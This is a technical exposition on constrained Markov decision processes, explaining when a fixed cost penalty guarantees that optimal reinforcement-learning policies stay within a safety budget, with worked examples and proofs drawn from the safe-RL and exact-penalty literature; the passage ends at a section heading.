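# When a cost penalty makes the best policy safe in constrained Markov decision processes

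## The constrained problem and the question about penalties

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in a sequence of steps. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that learn good behaviour in such a process from experience. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number to each step, a cost, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the classic treatment of constrained processes.

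Practitioners often drop the limit, maximise the reward minus some multiple of the cost, and hope that the resulting behaviour stays within the limit. This provably works for some problems, but for others it provably fails no matter how large the multiple is. Telling these cases apart takes a few definitions.

### Rewards, costs and the budget

In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) use a cart that must balance a pole while moving along a track to a target. An obstacle hangs over the track before the target. An upright pole would hit it, so the cart has to let the pole tip, pass underneath and recover. The reward is 1 when the cart reaches the target and 0 otherwise. There is a separate cost of 1 for a fallen pole, for a collision, and for a cart that leaves its limits. Reaching the target conflicts with keeping the pole up, which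 is a good reason to count them separately.

A process has finitely many states s and actions a, a starting distribution ρ over states, a reward r(s,a) and a nonnegative cost c(s,a). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one fixed action in each state, while a randomised policy draws an action according to set probabilities. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later steps count for less by giving rewards and costs t steps from the start a weight of γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps keeps about 37% of its value.

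The reward return and the cost return of a policy are its expected discounted totals:

J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ].

The largest cost return allowed is the budget d, and the constrained problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy safe if it satisfies the cumulative cost constraint. Here, "safe" without a qualifier also means J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C is the true cost return, not an estimate from a fixed dataset.

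In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. With a budget, the best policy may have to be random, and it may depend on the starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a two-state example, restated here with non-negative costs. Let γ = 0, so that only the first step matters, and let the budget be 1. An agent that starts on the right earns reward 1 at cost 0. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for reward 0 and cost 1, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 2.

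Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. Always moving has a cost return of 1.6, which is over the budget of 1, while always staying has a cost return of 0.8, which is under it. The best safe policy stays with probability 0.75 and moves otherwise, which brings the cost return to exactly 1. If the agent starts on the left only two thirds of the time, the best probability of staying falls to 0.5, because starts on the right incur less cost and leave more of the budget for moving on the left. So the best safe policy randomises and depends on where the agent is likely to start.

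According to the same post, a randomised policy raises awkward questions about accountability and explanation, for example in a self-driving car. But the best deterministic safe policy can be much worse than the best randomised one, and deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### Occupancy measures

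J_R and J_C are complicated functions of the probabilities in a policy, since an action taken now changes every later state. A change of variables makes both of them linear. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action:

m(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The entries of m add up to 1/(1 − γ), though some authors multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. The returns are weighted sums over all state-action pairs, J_R = Σ m(s,a) r(s,a) and J_C = Σ m(s,a) c(s,a).

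Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits have to balance. For each state s,

Σₐ m(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ m(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The left side is the discounted time that the agent spends in s. The right side is what flows in, first from the starting distribution and then from earlier steps. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, set out the correspondence in both directions. Every policy gives an m that satisfies these equations, and every non-negative m that satisfies them comes from a policy, which one recovers by dividing: π(a|s) = m(s,a) / Σₐ′ m(s,a′). In a state that the agent never visits the division is impossible, and the policy there can be anything.

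Letting policies depend on the whole history doesn't make any new returns achievable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that, for any such policy, the same division produces a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same reward and cost returns.

Since m is bounded and must satisfy finitely many linear equations and inequalities, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, usually in many more than three dimensions. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) credits this fact to Derman (1970). The corners are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Wu and colleagues give a proof, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to processes with uncertain dynamics, builds on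 the same description.

This picture explains the two-state example. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so an ordinary process has a deterministic best policy. The budget J_C ≤ d cuts off part of the polytope, which can create new corners in the middle of old edges. A best safe policy that has to randomise lies on the cut, where J_C = d.

### Three kinds of safety

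A limit on expected cost is only one meaning of safety. A delivery van might incur a cost of 1 for every minute it spends above the speed limit, with a budget of five minutes per round (ignoring discounting for now).

Under *expected-cost safety*, the van's average time spent speeding must not exceed five minutes per round. A driver who doesn't speed on nine rounds out of ten but speeds for 50 minutes on the tenth meets this requirement. Under *every-run safety*, no single round may include more than five minutes of speeding, so that driver fails. *Failure avoidance* requires that the van never enter a particular state, such as a collision with a pedestrian, no matter how many rounds it completes safely.

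Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the first two demands as E[total cost] ≤ d and P(total cost ≤ d) = 1. They describe constraints on expectations as concerning averaged safety. Constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually give a higher level of safety but less reward. Every-run safety implies expected-cost safety, since a quantity that never exceeds five cannot average more than five. The converse is false, as the van example shows. Papers differ on which version they treat as the default. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, states its problems in the probability-1 form and requires the constraints to hold even while the agent is still learning.

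With a budget of zero, expected-cost safety and every-run safety are equivalent. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the total is zero with probability one. Failure avoidance can therefore be expressed as a cost constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to entering the failure state and setting d = 0. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) does this for deterministic systems, where a controller avoids failure if and only if its discounted risk is exactly zero.

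A small positive budget is a much weaker constraint than it looks. Berducci and Grosu correctly read the cost return of a 0-or-1 violation signal as a failure probability discounted over time, but the discounting can make a late failure count for very little. With γ = 0.95, a policy that is certain to crash at step 100 has a cost return of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. It therefore satisfies a budget of 0.01, which sounds like a one per cent chance of failure.

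### Why people use penalties

The penalty approach replaces the reward r(s,a) with r(s,a) − λc(s,a), where λ ≥ 0 is a chosen penalty weight. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) defines this penalised reward and notes that its return is J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), the penalised objective. This equality holds only if reward and cost have the same discount factor. The problem is then an ordinary, unconstrained Markov decision process with the penalised reward.

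That is most of the appeal. Anyone with a working reinforcement learning algorithm can run it unchanged. Constrained processes do have an exact method, linear programming over occupancy measures, but as Chow and colleagues observe, it is unclear how to extend it when nobody knows the transition probabilities or when the states are too many to list. With a fixed λ, by contrast, standard algorithms apply. (Methods that adjust λ during training belong to the theory of the Lagrangian, which treats λ as a price on the budget.)

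Massiani and colleagues complain that practitioners treat the size of the penalty for failure as a mere heuristic. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems. Penalty methods therefore often work, and a theory of them has to explain why they succeed as well as why they fail.

### What it means for the objective to prefer safe policies

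It is natural to say that a large enough λ makes the objective prefer safe policies. That could mean at least three things:

- Every maximiser of the penalised objective is safe.
- At least one maximiser is safe.
- Every safe policy scores above every unsafe one.

They differ even for a van that makes a single trip. Driving fast has reward 1 and cost 1, driving slowly has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is ½. This is a one-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, relabelled and with the rewards shifted by a constant. If the van drives fast with probability q, its expected reward and expected cost both equal q, so the policy is safe when q ≤ ½ and the penalised objective is (1 − λ)q.

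For λ below 1, the only maximiser is always driving fast, which is unsafe. At λ = 1, every policy scores zero, so every policy is a maximiser. At least one of them is safe, but requiring only that is too weak, because always driving fast is also a maximiser. For λ above 1, the only maximiser is always driving slowly, so every maximiser is safe.

Requiring every safe policy to score higher than every unsafe one is stricter than requiring the best policy to be safe. If the van can also deliver to the wrong address, at reward −5 and cost 0, then with λ = 2 the only maximiser is still driving slowly, which is safe. But delivering to the wrong address, also safe, scores −5, while driving fast, which is unsafe, scores −1. A larger λ corrects this ranking, but other pairs need a still larger one. For example, driving fast half the time and going to the wrong address the other half is safe, while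 driving fast 51% of the time and slowly otherwise is unsafe. The safe policy scores higher only if λ exceeds 251. If 51% becomes 50.1%, λ must exceed 2,501. The required λ grows without bound as the percentage approaches 50, so no finite λ ranks all the safe policies above all the unsafe ones, even in this toy problem.

Such a ranking is also more than a designer needs. Nobody deploys the wrong-address policy, because an optimiser never selects it. The designer needs whichever policy the optimiser does select to be safe, so the main question about penalties is when *every* maximiser is safe. If only one were safe, safety would depend on how the algorithm breaks ties, since the penalised objective gives all maximisers the same value. Wu and colleagues study this hazard in a related setting, where a leader adjusts a follower's rewards, and show that the leader's payoff can depend on which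 of several equally good responses the follower picks.

A maximiser can be safe and still have a lower reward return than the best safe policy. In the single-trip problem, the best safe policy drives fast half the time and has a reward return of ½. For every λ above 1, the maximiser always drives slowly and has a reward return of 0. No λ makes the best safe policy the only maximiser. Massiani and colleagues' definition of a "safe value function" requires every optimal controller to be optimal for the constrained problem as well as safe.

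In general, that stronger demand cannot be met. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward function that stays the same over time cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constrained processes. A penalised reward with a fixed λ is such a function. But the result is about reproducing the constrained problem, including its optimum, and a policy can be safe without doing that. For example, a van that always drives slowly stays within its budget even though it has solved the wrong problem.

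## Two basic sufficient conditions: slack below the budget, or a gap above zero cost

Every maximiser of the penalised objective is safe if at least one safe policy scores higher than every unsafe policy. The safe policy gives up some reward, so its lower cost has to make up the difference. It can do so if the safe policy's cost is some way below the budget, or if every unsafe policy's cost is some way above it.

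### Slack below the budget

Suppose that some policy π₀ has a cost return of at most d − ξ, with ξ > 0. The number ξ is the slack. Let R* be the supremum of J_R over all policies, which is the highest reward return or, if no policy attains a highest one, the limit that the returns approach. Choose any positive λ with

λ ≥ (R* − J_R(π₀)) / ξ.

Then π₀ outscores every unsafe policy. To see this, let π be unsafe, so that J_C(π) > d. Since λ is positive and J_R(π) is at most R*,

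J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) < R* − λd.

The cost return of π₀ is at most d − ξ, which gives

J_R(π₀) − λJ_C(π₀) ≥ J_R(π₀) + λξ − λd.

Our choice of λ makes λξ at least R* − J_R(π₀), so the right side, and therefore the score of π₀, is at least R* − λd. The score of π is strictly less than R* − λd, so every maximiser is safe.

Requiring λ > 0 matters only when π₀ already earns R*, which makes the bound zero. With λ = 0, an unsafe policy that also earns R* would tie with π₀.

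For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so no reward return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The budget is 1, and π₀ has a reward return of 4 and a cost return of 0.5, so ξ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The condition is then λ ≥ (10 − 4)/0.5 = 12. With λ = 12, π₀ scores 4 − 12 × 0.5 = −2, and every unsafe policy scores less than 10 − 12 = −2.

A π₀ with a higher reward return doesn't always give a smaller λ. In the same problem, a policy that does nothing, for reward 0 and cost 0, has slack 1 and gives λ = 10. A policy with reward return 6 and cost return 0.8 has slack 0.2 and gives λ = 20. The bound can also be larger than necessary, because it allows for an unsafe policy that earns R* while barely exceeding the budget, and such a policy may not exist. A designer who solves the unconstrained problem first and finds that R* is 7 instead of 10 can reduce the earlier λ of 12 to 6. The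 exact threshold for λ comes from the theory of Lagrange multipliers.

The proof compares two numbers and assumes nothing about the structure of the set of policies, which doesn't have to be finite or convex (meaning that mixtures of allowed policies are also allowed). So it holds for neural networks of a fixed size, or for deterministic policies only, as long as π₀ belongs to the class over which the algorithm maximises. If π₀ lies outside that class, the proof doesn't apply, since every policy in the class might be unsafe.

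Optimisation theorists call the existence of such a π₀ Slater's condition. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, notes that in convex problems this condition ensures that a penalty applied only to the excess over the limit recovers the solutions of the constrained problem. That stronger conclusion requires convexity, but slack is enough if the designer only wants safety.

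Finding a suitable π₀ is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that, with a single constraint, one can check whether any safe policy exists by solving an ordinary MDP with the constrained quantity as its only objective, which here means minimising J_C. If the minimum is below d, the policy that attains it has the most slack.

Slack is a common assumption in research on constrained processes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume a "strictly safe" policy with cost c₀ below the limit τ, in a process that runs for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent knows the policy in one version and only c₀ in the other. The slack condition works in both, because the reward return lies between 0 and H, so λ = H/(τ − c₀) is large enough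 even if nobody knows which policy attains c₀. Their algorithms don't fix λ in this way, but their guaranteed bound on regret, the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy while learning, also contains the factor 1/(τ − c₀) and so grows as the slack shrinks.

Choosing λ too large never makes the maximisers unsafe. Let π be a maximiser at λ and π′ a maximiser at a larger weight λ′. Then

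J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) ≥ J_R(π′) − λJ_C(π′)  and  J_R(π′) − λ′J_C(π′) ≥ J_R(π) − λ′J_C(π).

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(J_C(π) − J_C(π′)) ≥ 0, so the cost return can't rise as the weight increases. The first inequality then implies that the reward return can't rise either. An overestimate of λ may therefore reduce the reward return, so a tight bound is worth looking for even though a loose one is safe.

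### A gap above zero cost

With d = 0 there is no slack, because the safe policies are those with a cost return of exactly zero. A gap above the budget can help instead.

Suppose that π₀ has zero cost and that every unsafe policy has a cost return of at least δ > 0. Choose any

λ > (R* − J_R(π₀)) / δ.

An unsafe policy then scores at most R* − λδ. This is less than J_R(π₀), which is the score of π₀ because π₀ incurs no penalty. So π₀ again outscores every unsafe policy, and every maximiser is safe. This time λ must be strictly greater than the bound, because an unsafe policy could have reward R* and cost exactly δ, and would tie with π₀ if λ equalled the bound.

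With a zero budget, the maximiser is also the best safe policy, because safe policies incur no penalty and so the penalised objective ranks them by reward return alone. A gap therefore meets the stronger condition that Massiani and colleagues set for a safe value function. With a positive budget, the maximiser is not guaranteed to be the best safe policy, as the single-trip van example showed.

A gap always exists among the deterministic policies of a finite process. With n states and k actions, there are at most kⁿ such policies (1,048,576 for ten states and four actions), so their cost returns form a finite list. The gap δ is the smallest positive number in that list. If none is positive, every policy is safe and there is nothing to prove.

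Randomised policies have no gap, because a policy that follows π₀ with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe policy otherwise is unsafe, and its cost return shrinks to zero with ε. But if λ is above the bound for deterministic policies, every maximiser still has zero cost, even if it is randomised. Its occupancy measure is a weighted average of corners of the occupancy polytope, and these corners belong to deterministic policies. The penalised objective is linear in the occupancy measure, so the maximiser's score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores. No corner scores above the maximum, so every corner with positive weight must attain it. By the gap condition, those corners all have zero cost, and so does the maximiser.

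The same reasoning applies when the budget d is positive and equals the lowest achievable cost return. All safe policies then have a cost return of exactly d, and the unsafe deterministic ones exceed d by at least some fixed gap, so we can measure costs from d instead of from zero. If the lowest cost return is below d, there is slack, and the slack condition applies. So in any finite process that has a safe policy, some finite λ makes every maximiser safe, though that λ may be impractically large.

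### How small the gap can be

An event of cost 1 that happens with probability p after t steps adds only pγᵗ to J_C, so δ can be very small.

Suppose a van can skip a brake inspection before setting off. Skipping earns an immediate reward of 1, but with probability p the brakes fail t steps later, at a cost of 1. Inspecting earns nothing and costs nothing. With a budget of zero, skipping is unsafe, and its penalised score is 1 − λpγᵗ. Inspecting scores higher only if λ > 1/(pγᵗ). With γ = 0.99, any λ above 1 is enough if failure is certain and immediate. If the probability of failure is 1%, λ must exceed 100. If the failure also comes 100 steps later, λ must exceed about 273, and at 500 steps it must exceed about 15,200. These thresholds are exact for the two-policy problem, so the dependence on delay doesn't come from a loose proof.

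For a finite process there is a crude general bound. If a deterministic policy ever incurs a cost, it can reach a costly state by a path that visits no state twice, and such a path has at most n − 1 transitions. Let ρ_min, p_min and c_min be the smallest positive starting probability, transition probability and cost. Then

δ ≥ ρ_min · (γ p_min)ⁿ⁻¹ · c_min.

With ten states, a fixed starting state, γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.1 and c_min = 1, the right side is about 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If R* is 10 and π₀ earns 4, a designer relying on this bound would need a λ of more than 15 billion. The true gap is usually much larger, but finding it requires some knowledge of how soon mistakes lead to costs and how likely they are to do so. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that every unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within a known number of steps and derives the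 size of the penalty from that number, much as an analysis based on the time to failure does.

### A problem that no finite penalty makes safe

With infinitely many basic choices, there may be no gap above zero cost. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, a number a between 0 and 1, with reward √a and cost a. For example, a could measure how far a van exceeds the speed limit, where the first bit of speeding saves the most time. The budget is zero, so only a = 0 is safe.

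The penalised objective is √a − λa. Its slope is 1/(2√a) − λ, which is zero at

a = 1/(4λ²).

This point lies in the allowed range when λ is at least 1/2. (For smaller λ the best choice is a = 1.) It scores 1/(4λ), which is positive, whereas the safe choice scores zero, so the maximiser is unsafe at every finite λ. With λ = 1 the agent picks a = 0.25, with λ = 10 it picks 0.0025, and with λ = 100 it picks 0.000025. The cost approaches zero as λ grows, which Dolgopolik proves must happen whenever the penalised problems have solutions.

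Randomising doesn't help, since any lottery over values of a scores less than the best single a. The problem doesn't come from a lack of convexity either, because the reward is concave in a and the cost is linear. A small positive budget does fix it. With d = 0.01, the choice a = 0 has slack of 0.01 and the slack condition gives λ = 100, although λ = 5 is enough, since 1/(4 · 5²) = 0.01.

### What the reward must not do

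When the reward is √a, going from 0 to a gains √a of reward for a units of cost, or 1/√a per unit. This ratio grows without limit as a approaches zero, so for any penalty weight λ the designer sets, some small violation gains more reward than the penalty subtracts.

For a zero budget this ratio settles the matter completely. Let V₀ be the highest reward return of any zero-cost policy, and suppose some policy attains it. Consider, for every unsafe π,

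(J_R(π) − V₀) / J_C(π).

If the ratio never exceeds some number L, then any positive λ > L gives J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) < V₀ for every unsafe π, so every maximiser is safe. If the ratio has no upper bound, then for any λ some unsafe policy has a ratio larger than λ. That policy scores more than V₀, so it beats every safe policy.

Dolgopolik proves this for constrained optimisation in general, where a penalty is "exact" if the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one at every large enough finite weight. The theorem gives the smallest such weight as the supremum of the ratio, or zero if the supremum is negative. It applies directly when d = 0, because the safe policies are then exactly those with zero cost. With a positive budget, safe policies can also incur a penalty, so the theory does not cover the plain penalised objective.

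A gap bounds the ratio, since the numerator is at most R* − V₀ and the denominator is at least δ. A gap isn't necessary, though. If the reward is 3a instead of √a, unsafe costs still get arbitrarily close to zero, but the ratio is always 3, so any λ above 3 works. At λ = 3, every choice ties. Randomised policies in a finite process behave like this linear example because mixing in a small share of an unsafe policy scales down the gain and the cost together. No mixture can therefore exceed the highest ratio among deterministic unsafe policies.

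A designer can create the √a problem without noticing by squaring a cost signal to make it smooth. With b = √a, the example has reward b and cost b². The reward is now linear, but the cost has zero slope at b = 0, so a small violation adds almost no cost. Dolgopolik shows more generally that a smooth penalty that is zero on the safe set and positive elsewhere has zero slope at the boundary of that set, so it can't offset a reward that is still rising there.

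*A Unified Regularity Condition for Optimal Control* (Abbasov, 2026), which credits the idea of exact penalties to Eremin and Zangwill in the 1960s, gives separate sufficient conditions for the objective and the penalty. The objective must be Lipschitz near the safe set, meaning its slope stays below some fixed number. The penalty's slope must stay above some positive number at every unsafe point. The example breaks the first condition when written in terms of a and the second when written in terms of b. The ratio of reward to cost is the same in both versions, so it is more reliable to check.

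Checking only near the best safe policy also isn't enough. Dolgopolik constructs a problem on the real line in which every point up to 0 is safe and the best safe point is 0. Close to 0, a penalty weight of 1 is enough to make 0 the best point. But at the points n², for whole numbers n, the gain over the safe optimum is 1/n and the violation is only 1/n², so the gain is again the square root of the violation. With a whole-number weight λ of at least 2, the penalised optimum is at 4λ², which moves further from 0 without limit as the weight grows. The example refutes a previously published theorem. For an agent, it would correspond to a family of policies, nothing like the safe one, that earn slightly more reward while exceeding the budget by even less.

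A third way to state the condition uses V(d), the best reward return available with budget d. Dolgopolik shows that, under a mild continuity assumption, a penalty is exact near a solution if and only if the problem is "calm" there, meaning that a small relaxation of the limit improves the nearby optimum by at most a fixed multiple of the relaxation. In the example, V(d) = √d, which rises infinitely steeply from d = 0. The gain per unit of extra budget is therefore unbounded near zero, and no finite penalty coefficient will stop the agent from exceeding a budget of zero.

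### Why no penalty ranks every safe policy above every unsafe one

Either condition ensures that one safe policy ranks above all the unsafe ones. The strongest reading of "prefers safe policies" requires every safe policy to rank above every unsafe one, which failed at every finite λ for the single-trip van.

The pairs of policies that broke the ranking there depend on randomisation. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study the strongest reading for deterministic policies only. They fix a set of acceptable policies and, in what they call the "range" version of the task, look for a reward under which each acceptable policy scores above each unacceptable one. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both states. Giving the second action a lower reward than the first makes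 the other three policies score above that one.

They prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward function works. If the process is finite, one always works for a set defined by a cost budget. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the highest-cost safe policy and the lowest-cost unsafe policy differ in cost by some positive amount. Any λ greater than the range of reward returns divided by that amount ranks every safe policy above every unsafe one.

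If policies can be randomised, there is no longer a gap in cost between safe and unsafe policies. Suppose d = 0, two safe policies have reward returns 4 and 3, and an unsafe policy has reward return 10 and cost return 2. With λ = 1,000, the unsafe policy scores −1,990. A mixture that follows the better safe policy with probability 0.9995 and the unsafe one otherwise has cost return 0.001, so it is unsafe. But it scores 0.9995 · 4 − 0.0005 · 1,990, or about 3.003, which beats the safe policy with reward return 3. For a larger λ, the same argument works with a smaller probability of following the unsafe policy. So whenever an unsafe policy exists and two safe policies differ in reward return, the strongest reading fails at every λ. If all the safe policies have the same reward return, a large enough λ ranks them all above the unsafe ones in a finite process.

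Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, reach the same obstacle from the theory of rational preference. Their "Safety First" axiom ranks any lottery with a positive chance of a critically unsafe outcome below every lottery with no chance of it. They show that this contradicts the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. If p and q are both safe and r is the unsafe outcome, every mixture containing any r is worse than q, while pure p is better than q, so no mixture is exactly as good as q. Maximising the expectation of a single number always satisfies continuity, so Safety First requires two numbers. Options are compared first by their probability of safety, and then by reward if they are equally safe.

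Even so, ranking policies by a single number can select the best safe ones. In a finite process with a zero-cost policy, the penalised objective does this once λ is above the gap bound, so it selects the same policies as comparing cost first and reward second. The two orderings share the same top policies, but their full rankings never agree unless the safe policies are all equally good.

With a positive budget the exception is slightly different. Mixing a tiny share of an unsafe policy into a policy whose cost return is exactly d gives an unsafe policy with almost the same score. If every safe policy outscores this mixture, however tiny the share, then no safe policy can score below the original one. Any two policies with cost return d must therefore have equal scores, and hence equal reward returns. If some policies lie strictly below the budget and others above it, linearity on the polytope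 then forces J_R = α + kJ_C for all policies, with constants α and k. In this unusual case, any nonnegative λ above k ranks all the safe policies above all the unsafe ones, even though the safe policies may differ in reward.

Ideally, a designer would want to rank policies by cost when they are over the limit and by reward when they are within it. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no reward based only on the current state and action reproduces this ordering if the limit lies strictly between the lowest and highest achievable costs, except when reward and low cost already rank all policies identically. Their proof uses a more general theorem that if any such reward reproduces an ordering built from several returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Penalties provide these weighted sums, so no other reward of this kind can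 reproduce such an ordering if every penalty fails to.

Skalse and Abate require the full ordering because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the policies that an algorithm returns. This concern is reasonable, but addressing it only requires that policies scoring close to the maximum be safe. With slack, a designer can ensure this by raising λ. In the example with budget 1, raising λ from 12 to 14 lowers the score of π₀ to −3 and keeps the score of every unsafe policy below −4, so an algorithm that comes within 1 of the maximum still returns a safe policy.

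## Penalties for entering failure states when the dynamics are deterministic

With a zero budget, the penalty must be large enough to deter a mistake whose cost may arrive much later, as in the brake-inspection example. In a deterministic process, where the state and action determine the next state, a single number can bound this delay for every mistake. A simple formula then gives a large enough penalty.

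The requirement here is failure avoidance, for an agent that starts where it can still avoid failure.

### Viable states and lost states

Suppose a van moves along a straight road divided into cells, and its speed is the number of cells it covers per step. At the start of each step the driver can cut the speed by at most 1. If the driver brakes as hard as possible from speed 5, the van covers 4, 3, 2 and then 1 cells before it stops, 10 in total. If a wall stands 8 cells ahead, the van hasn't hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer avoid the crash. Even with the hardest braking, the van hits the wall on the third step. From speed 4, it could stop after 6 cells, short of the wall.

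A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it avoids failure forever. A lost state is not yet a failure, but every sequence of actions from it leads to failure. The van is in a viable state at speed 4 and a lost state at speed 5. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma call lost states irrecoverable. Massiani and colleagues call the set of viable states the viability kernel, a term from viability theory, a branch of control theory.

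Once an action takes the van from a viable state to a lost one, the van will eventually crash whatever the driver does next. Forbidding only the actions that cause a crash on the next step is therefore not enough. At speed 5 and 8 cells from the wall, no action does that, and when the rule first forbids an action, it forbids all of them. A policy is safe exactly when it never leaves the viable set.

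The time to failure is the largest number of steps the agent can delay failure from a lost state. It is 3 for the van above. If the van's top speed is 5, the time to failure is never more than 4, because hard braking stops the van within five steps and it doesn't move on the fifth. Thomas, Luo and Ma use a similar example of a car to argue that an agent often needs to look only a short way ahead, about as far as its stopping time. They ask the engineer to specify the failure states but not the lost states, since identifying the lost states would require knowing the dynamics.

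### A penalty from the time to failure

Let H be the largest number of steps from an action that leaves the viable set to the resulting failure, counting that action. H is one more than the longest time to failure, so it is 5 for the van. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After a failure the agent stays in the failure state and receives −C at every step for ever. Thomas, Luo and Ma prove that every optimal policy avoids failure if

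C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The proof compares two actions in a viable state. After an action that leaves the viable set, the agent collects at most r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, which is worth at most

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ).

Failing sooner cannot increase this return, since the condition on C ensures that −C is no more than r_max. After an action that stays in the viable set, the agent can avoid failure forever, so its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the lowest reward at every step. The safe action is better if the first return is smaller than this lower bound. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives the bound on C.

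In their assumption, they count H from the lost state, but in their proof they count it from the action that leads there. Under their definition, the exponent should therefore be H + 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, this correction raises the bound only from 0.106 to 0.117 for γ = 0.99 and H = 10, but from 193 to 215 for γ = 0.9 and H = 50.

The table shows the bound for rewards between 0 and 1, with H counted from the action. The last column gives C as an equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ).

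| γ | H | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

Even a C as small as 0.11 can deter failure, because the agent incurs it at every step forever after. The discounted sum of these penalties is 10.6 at the moment of failure and about 9.6 ten steps earlier, which is also the value of ten steps at the maximum reward. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, discounting makes the penalty almost 200 times smaller at the time of the decision it should influence.

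This guarantee holds even without a gap in cost. On an endless road a van can crash arbitrarily late, so unsafe policies can have cost returns arbitrarily close to zero. But if the agent leaves the viable set at step N, a safe policy could have copied it up to that step, so any gain over the best safe policy must come from rewards from that step onward. Discounting multiplies both the possible gain and the cost of failure by γᴺ, which cancels in their ratio. The ratio therefore stays bounded, which is the condition a zero budget requires.

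### Values inside and outside the viable set

The bound assumes the worst about rewards everywhere. Massiani and colleagues derive a finer threshold from the value of each state, which is the highest return available from it. For discrete time, their condition is

r_out + γV_out < r_in + γV_in.

On the left, r_out is the highest reward for any action that leads outside the viable set, and V_out is the highest penalised value of any state outside it. On the right, r_in is the lowest reward for any action that leads to a viable state, and V_in is the lowest value of any viable state when the agent must avoid failure.

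The condition is sufficient because a safe controller can do better than any trajectory that leaves the viable set. The controller can follow that trajectory to its last viable state and collect the same rewards. From there, the trajectory earns at most the left side of the condition, while the controller can earn at least the right side, so leaving is never optimal. The condition isn't necessary, because it compares the best state outside the viable set with the worst state inside it, and these may be so far apart that the agent never has to choose between them.

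A failure penalty lowers V_out. Massiani and colleagues charge a single penalty p on entry into the failure state, after which the process ends, and they assume that the time to failure never exceeds some number T_f. If R is the highest reward outside the viable set, then

V_out ≤ R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − pγ^(T_f).

Substituting this into the condition gives a finite threshold,

p* = [ R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_in ] / γ^(T_f),

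and every optimal controller is safe for any p > p*.

Raising p above p* leaves the optimum unchanged, because an agent that never fails never incurs the penalty. The value of a viable state then equals its value in the constrained problem, and this is true for each viable state, not just on average over a starting distribution. Only the values of nonviable states continue to fall as p increases. The constrained problem is an ordinary Markov decision process restricted to viable states and the actions that stay within them, so it also has a deterministic best policy. None of these results extends to positive budgets, as a two-action example in the same paper shows.

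*Safe Value Functions* gives no general method for computing p*, since doing so requires V_in and T_f, and knowing both already means knowing a good deal about the solution. The formula is more useful for showing which factors raise p*. A follow-up, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), restates the theorem in optimisation terms: the discounted cost of failure is an exact penalty, but it is no longer exact when a reward for random behaviour (entropy regularisation) is added.

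### What happens after a failure

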